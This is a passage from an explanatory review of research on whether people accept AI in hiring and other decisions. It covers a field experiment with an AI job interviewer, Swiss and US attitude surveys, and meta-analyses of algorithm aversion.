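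This could reflect distrust of the AI or a preference for first-hand impressions. The comparison can't separate the two because recruiters reviewed only human interviews that they had conducted themselves. They might have discounted a colleague's interview just as much.

### What applicants chose when they chose the AI

Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. A human would judge them in either case, so this result does not necessarily contradict the surveys in which job seekers strongly preferred a human decision-maker.

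The web page where applicants chose their interviewer stated that they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience, while a human interview would depend on the recruiter's availability. It gave no information about how accurate or fair either interviewer was, how often each led to an offer, or who would make the hiring decision. Anna explained at the start of her interviews that a human would decide, so some applicants may have chosen without knowing this.

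Convenience probably explains much of the AI's popularity. Among applicants who had already come to a recruitment centre, for whom convenience should matter less, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied online. Attitudes may also have mattered. In a small follow-up survey, 77% of applicants who expected AI to help them at work chose the AI, compared with 65% of those who expected it to harm them.

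Applicants who could not choose their interviewer seemed content with either a human or an AI. Both groups accepted offers at similar rates and were about equally likely to recommend the firm. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but about 3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, so the most dissatisfied may be missing. In the interview transcripts, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

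These results need not conflict with the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, in which GPT put some candidates off. GPT scored applications, whereas Anna only collected information. People may not mind answering a machine's questions as long as they expect a person to judge the answers. The field experiment did not test this directly, because in no group did the AI also make the decision.

### What an applicant's choice reveals

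Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test and 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8. An employer could therefore treat the choice as a clue to ability.

Suppose half of 200 applicants are strong, and 60% of the strong applicants and 90% of the weak ones choose the AI. Then 60 strong and 90 weak applicants choose the AI, so 40% of that group are strong. Of the 50 who choose a human, 40 are strong, or 80%. An employer who knew this would be more sceptical of a good interview from someone who had chosen the AI. The real differences in test scores were far smaller, and the employer already had the scores, so the choice would add less information than in this example.

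Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises research by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi on who gains from this information. They used data from the same field experiment to model applicants and employers. The table compares the outcome of offering a choice of interviewer with that of assigning one.

| Does the employer use the choice as information? | Employer | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
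| No | Loses | Gain overall, and more strong and weak applicants get jobs |
| Yes, but applicants don't know | Gains a lot | Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose |
| Yes, and applicants know | Gains slightly | Strong applicants gain slightly and weak ones lose |

When the employer ignores which interviewer applicants chose, applicants can pick the one who makes them look better, and the employer takes the flattering result at face value. Workers in the labour market set up by Dargnies and colleagues had a similar incentive.

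When an employer judges applicants partly by whether they choose an AI or a human interviewer, a weak applicant who picks the AI because it can call her that evening may unknowingly hurt her chances. If she knows how the employer will interpret her choice, she can no longer choose freely, because picking a human to make a better impression may mean a less convenient interview. Chicago Booth suggests that protecting such applicants may require limiting how employers use this information or assigning interviewers at random. In simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results.

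The strategic cases come from the model. In the field experiment, recruiters handling online applications couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it, so they couldn't take that choice into account. Nobody told applicants that their choice might count. The model's predictions about what they would do if they knew still need testing with real applicants.

The findings also make it harder to measure trust by such choices. An applicant may choose the AI because she trusts it, because it is available sooner or because she expects it to miss her weaknesses. In the last case, she might switch to a human if she learned the AI was better at detecting them.

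### Varying accuracy with real applicants

The applicants in the Philippines wanted real jobs, and recruiters decided who got them. Few laboratory experiments have stakes like these. But everyone in the choice group saw the same two options and no accuracy figures, so the 78% figure does not measure how many would have changed their minds if they had known that one interviewer produced better decisions. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied also had real stakes, but no one varied the accuracy of their job test.

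Of these studies, only Dell'Acqua's randomly varied an algorithm's overall accuracy. His recruiters could follow or ignore each recommendation, but they could not hand the whole task over to the AI. The AI's real accuracy changed along with its description, so the results don't separate the effect of the stated accuracy from the effect of recruiters' experience with the AI's advice.

A recruitment firm could test the effect of stated accuracy without deceiving anyone. It could offer all applicants the same choice between an AI and a human interviewer, and tell a random half about each one's past performance. Choosing which figure to give them is difficult. PSG could have reported that AI interviews led to more offers, which would probably have made the AI even more popular, but a higher offer rate is not the same as higher accuracy. To measure accuracy, the firm would have to hire some applicants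 it would otherwise reject. Entry-level jobs with high turnover are among the cheapest places to try this, because the firm already expects many recruits to leave.

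## Opinion surveys and meta-analyses

Politicians deciding whether an algorithm may reject job applicants can consult opinion surveys, which measure what large samples of people say they would accept, and meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments. The two seem to conflict on how attitudes to AI are changing. In a Swiss survey, acceptance of AI fell after ChatGPT appeared, while a large meta-analysis found that resistance to AI had shrunk almost to zero.

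### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked two representative samples of Swiss adults the same questions. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview based on their CVs, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table averages their answers over all seven.

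| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human, without AI | 18.04% | 25.52% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.08% | 40.61% |
| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 29.98% | 26.07% |
| AI alone | 7.90% | 6.67% |
| Don't know | 2.00% | 1.14% |

The share who called a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%. But two thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI.

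Hiring was among the decisions for which people accepted AI least, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Baumann and colleagues report that in 2023 about 40% wanted only humans involved in high-impact decisions (hiring, diagnosis, therapy and prisoner release). That figure looks too high for diagnosis, because only 31% of the least educated respondents gave this answer, and they wanted more human control than others did. Hiring was also the only case in which the share of people who wanted AI to decide under human supervision rose slightly, from 18% to 20%.

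### Why acceptance could fall while AI improved

Under the delegation rule, people should be less willing to hand over a decision if they think the AI is less accurate, think the human is more accurate, or value human control more. The Swiss survey measured none of these. It did not describe how well the AI performed, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, so respondents had to guess. It also asked for the "optimal" way to decide. Someone who answered "only a human" may have expected a human to choose better candidates, or may have wanted a human regardless of the results. The 40% figure therefore does not show how many people would still refuse an AI they knew to be more accurate.

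The improvement in AI was also not obviously relevant to these decisions. People could see from ChatGPT that AI could write fluently, but that is little evidence that it can pick a good employee. They could also see it make mistakes. By the summer of 2023, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Some may have reacted like the participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments, who expected too much of a model and lost confidence when they watched it. Comparing people who had used ChatGPT with people who had not would help test this.

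Baumann and colleagues give more weight to news coverage. AI's share of Swiss news tripled, and stories about invented facts and biased systems may have made people wary. Differences between Switzerland's language regions fit this explanation. The share of people who wanted only humans to decide about ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups could use the same AI, so its performance alone can't explain this difference.

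People may also have started to picture something different when they read "artificial intelligence". The questionnaire gave a definition and examples to prevent this, but the examples included Alexa and self-driving cars, and a respondent who pictured Alexa choosing job candidates could reasonably have objected. Two surveys 17 months apart can't show which of these explanations is right, or even that ChatGPT was the cause. The later answers are also more than three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

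### What Americans would hand over in 2026

In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) cites this poll as background to a US survey about which of their own tasks people would give to an AI agent, a system that can carry out several steps by itself.

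In a survey conducted between April and July 2026, 289 US adults each considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96. Participants wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

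Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation participants wanted. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more on the automation scale. Participants also wanted more automation if they preferred the AI to take the lead in joint work (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling (0.08 per point). Privacy concerns made no difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

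The result for trust is consistent with the idea that beliefs about performance drive delegation, but trust in an agent can include much besides accuracy. Participants also rated their trust in a human worker, but the analysis left this out, so it can't show whether they compared the two. On average they trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02 out of 5), and trusted a team of both about as much as a human (3.43). The worry about fulfilment is closer to a real control premium, since making an agent more accurate would not make giving up a task any more enjoyable.

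Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over important steps. Some participants asked for this, including one who wanted an agent to find suitable appointments but get approval before booking them. However, only 9% of the usable written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or the final decision. Other participants may have taken their own control for granted, since they were describing how they wanted the AI to do the task.

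All of these people had used AI, and 62% had a positive view of it, so they were not typical Americans. They were also deciding what to do with their own tasks. Someone who happily lets an agent book her flights might still object when an employer lets one reject her job application.

### How to read a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis collects the results of many studies, converts them to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The conversion is necessary because one experiment may measure trust from 1 to 5 and another willingness to buy from 0 to 100. A common choice of scale is Cohen's $d$:

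$$d = \frac{\text{average response to AI} - \text{average response to humans}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose one group of applicants rates a decision by a formula at 4.0 out of 7 and another rates the same decision by a manager at 4.75. If the standard deviation is 1.5, $d$ is −0.5. A negative $d$ here means people favoured the human.

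If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a $d$ of −0.5 means there is about a 64% chance that a randomly chosen person who rated the manager gave a higher score than a randomly chosen person who rated the formula. For a $d$ of −0.2, the chance is about 56%, close to the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ. But $d$ doesn't show how much accuracy anyone would give up to keep the manager, or how many people would refuse the formula no matter how accurate it was.

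### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their "capability–personalization framework" holds that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of the individual. People favoured AI where both conditions held (average $d$ = 0.27) and humans otherwise (average $d$ = −0.50).

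The supplement to the article divides the second group further. These figures leave out eight extreme results.

| | AI seen as more capable | AI not seen as more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment seen as necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

Capability made a large difference in the top row but none in the bottom row, where people favoured humans even when they considered AI more capable. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that performance alone isn't enough to make people prefer AI, though it comes from only 14 samples. Qin and colleagues found much the same with 23 samples when they defined the groups differently.

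Hiring seems to belong in the bottom row. MIT's article about the research, *How we really judge AI* (2025), lists job interviews, therapy and medical diagnosis among the cases where people resist AI. In it, Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains that people see themselves as unique and feel that AI can't grasp their personal situation. Their objection is partly a doubt about accuracy, like that of the applicant with an unusual history. In this research, capability means how capable people think AI is at a type of decision, such as diagnosing cancer, so the findings can't show what people would do if they learned that a particular system judged people like them well.

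Results also vary widely around these averages. Even when both conditions for preferring AI were met, Qin and colleagues estimated that 80% of similar studies would produce a $d$ between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion to AI.

### A resistance that has shrunk

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average $d$ of −0.21. They also recorded how well the AI in each experiment performed compared with the human.

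| AI's performance compared with the human's | Number of effects | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 28 | −0.53 |
| Equal | 102 | −0.23 |
| Better | 35 | −0.11 |

When the AI outperformed the human, the average was close to zero and not statistically significant, so people had no clear preference for either. They still somewhat preferred humans when the two performed equally well. People therefore resisted AI less when it performed better, as the delegation rule predicts. This comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. The other 275 effects have no performance level, presumably because most of those experiments, like the Swiss survey, didn't tell people how well the AI performed.

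The average was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and almost exactly zero otherwise. People resisted AI that acted with little human involvement (−0.28) but hardly resisted AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), which fits the experiments on shared control.

Resistance has also declined over time. The next table shows judgments of the AI's competence and performance, feelings about it, and behavioural responses separately. Some of the behavioural responses were only stated intentions. The table leaves out 14 effects from before 2010.

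| Years | Judgments of competence | Feelings | Behavioural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the 2020s, participants rated AI as about as competent as humans, but they felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less inclined to use it. A small control premium would produce this pattern. However, the experiments differed from measure to measure, so the gap could also reflect differences in their tasks.

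*Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The analysis it summarizes can't really show that, because its latest articles date from 2023 and few of the experiments can have taken place after ChatGPT came out. Its last period also begins in 2020, so it includes years before ChatGPT.

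This helps to explain why the Swiss survey found the opposite. It measured a change over 17 months, most of them after the period covered by the meta-analysis. It also asked a cross-section of adults, aged 50 on average, about several decisions with serious consequences. Participants in the meta-analysis's experiments were 34 on average, and most of the effects concerned low-stakes tasks. The average effect in law and public safety was −0.45, about twice the overall average. Young people may have grown used to AI that recommends films while the wider public became more worried about AI that decides who gets a job or leaves prison.

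### Why the two reviews leave different impressions

The results of Qin and colleagues and of Zehnle and colleagues are more alike than their abstracts suggest. The first abstract suggests strong reactions in both directions and the second a weak aversion, but much of this difference comes from presentation. Averaging the four groups in the capability table, weighted by the number of samples in each, gives about −0.20, almost the same as the −0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues report. Zehnle and colleagues also estimate that new studies could find effects anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, so their small average conceals strong reactions in both directions too.

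The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest for robots ($d$ = −0.83). This is probably because the reviews included different studies. Zehnle and colleagues focused on consumers, and only 13 of their 440 effects involved something labelled a robot. Qin and colleagues covered a wider range of research, including social robots, automated decision aids and machine-written news, but no articles published after 2022.

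Their findings on attitudes and behaviour also seem to conflict. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. In the other review, the average was −0.11 for judgments of competence, −0.22 for behavioural responses and −0.31 for feelings, which puts behaviour between two kinds of attitude. If a review groups competence and feelings together as "attitudes", its result will depend on how many studies of each it includes.

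The meta-analyses agree that people favoured humans more when they evaluated both the human and the AI than when separate groups evaluated one each. Zehnle and colleagues reported an average of −0.38 when people evaluated both and −0.19 when they evaluated only one. An applicant who can choose between a manager and a formula may therefore react more strongly than someone who is only told that a formula will decide.

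### Attempts to reduce aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, reviewed experiments on making people less averse to algorithms. Across 32 studies with 89 effects, the interventions had an average effect of 0.23 on a scale almost identical to $d$. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest that future research test two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

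A typical intervention may not remove the average aversion of −0.21, even though the 0.23 is slightly larger in size. Researchers usually test remedies where they expect a problem, so the aversion in those experiments may have been larger than average.

Less aversion to algorithms is also not always an improvement. An employer could win acceptance for a bad hiring formula by citing its popularity and calling the hiring decision "objective", but popularity is only weak evidence that a formula chooses well, and the label makes it no more accurate. In the Zurich forecasting experiment described earlier, people were somewhat more willing to choose the algorithm's estimates when they could change them, but their final forecasts got slightly worse. A better measure of success would be whether people use an accurate algorithm more and an inaccurate one less.

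### Hypothetical questions and real judgments

In a 2024 working paper, *A Simple Explanation Reconciles "Algorithm Aversion" and "Algorithm Appreciation"*, Logg and Schlund argue that the findings conflict because some studies ask hypothetical questions and others observe real judgments. People show aversion, they propose, when asked what they would do in an imagined situation, and appreciation when they make a real judgment with an algorithm's advice in front of them. According to Sunstein and Gaffe's summary of the evidence, people in a variety of scenarios use algorithmic advice more consistently in real judgments than their answers to hypothetical questions suggest, though they consider it unclear whether this holds in all situations.

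If Logg and Schlund are right, the Swiss survey and most of the conjoint experiments exaggerate how much people would resist an algorithm in practice. Several results fit this view. The 2019 experiments on algorithm appreciation measured how people actually revised their estimates. In the selection experiments by Rabinovitch and colleagues, most people said they preferred human advisers but generally relied on algorithms just as much.

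Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their individual comparisons support this only modestly. The average effect was −0.16 in experiments with real incentives and −0.22 in the rest. It was −0.14 in studies that measured actual behaviour and −0.23 in those that did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. The few field studies showed slightly more aversion than other studies (−0.25 versus −0.21).

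Real stakes do not reliably lead people to prefer algorithms. In the 2015 experiments, most participants bet real money against the model after watching it. In the paid hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, two thirds of the managers kept control of a decision that the formula would have made better. Hypothetical questions also do not always produce aversion to algorithms. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings and found them about equally divided. Bambauer and Risch concluded from hypothetical cases that consumers prefer algorithms in a range of situations, partly because of cost and speed. Schaap and colleagues found no significant overall preference in their investment experiments, whether the money was imaginary or real.

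The contrast that Logg and Schlund describe may depend as much on what people are asked as on whether the situation is real. In hypothetical studies, researchers often ask who should decide, while in studies of real judgments they often measure how far people move towards advice. The managers who kept control in the paid hiring experiment faced real consequences, but they were choosing who should decide.

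Information about the algorithm also changes answers to hypothetical questions. When Sunstein and Reisch added a very brief account of the data an algorithm relied on, many more people chose it. Their preliminary results suggest that part of the aversion in surveys comes from people imagining a poor algorithm when the question doesn't describe one. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, the same research also found that many people clearly preferred humans or clearly preferred algorithms, and such brief information did not change their preference.

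The hypothetical question may be the relevant one for job applicants, because they never revise an estimate after seeing the formula's advice. They can only accept the employer's method, apply elsewhere or support a law against that method, and their general opinion of algorithms may determine which they choose.
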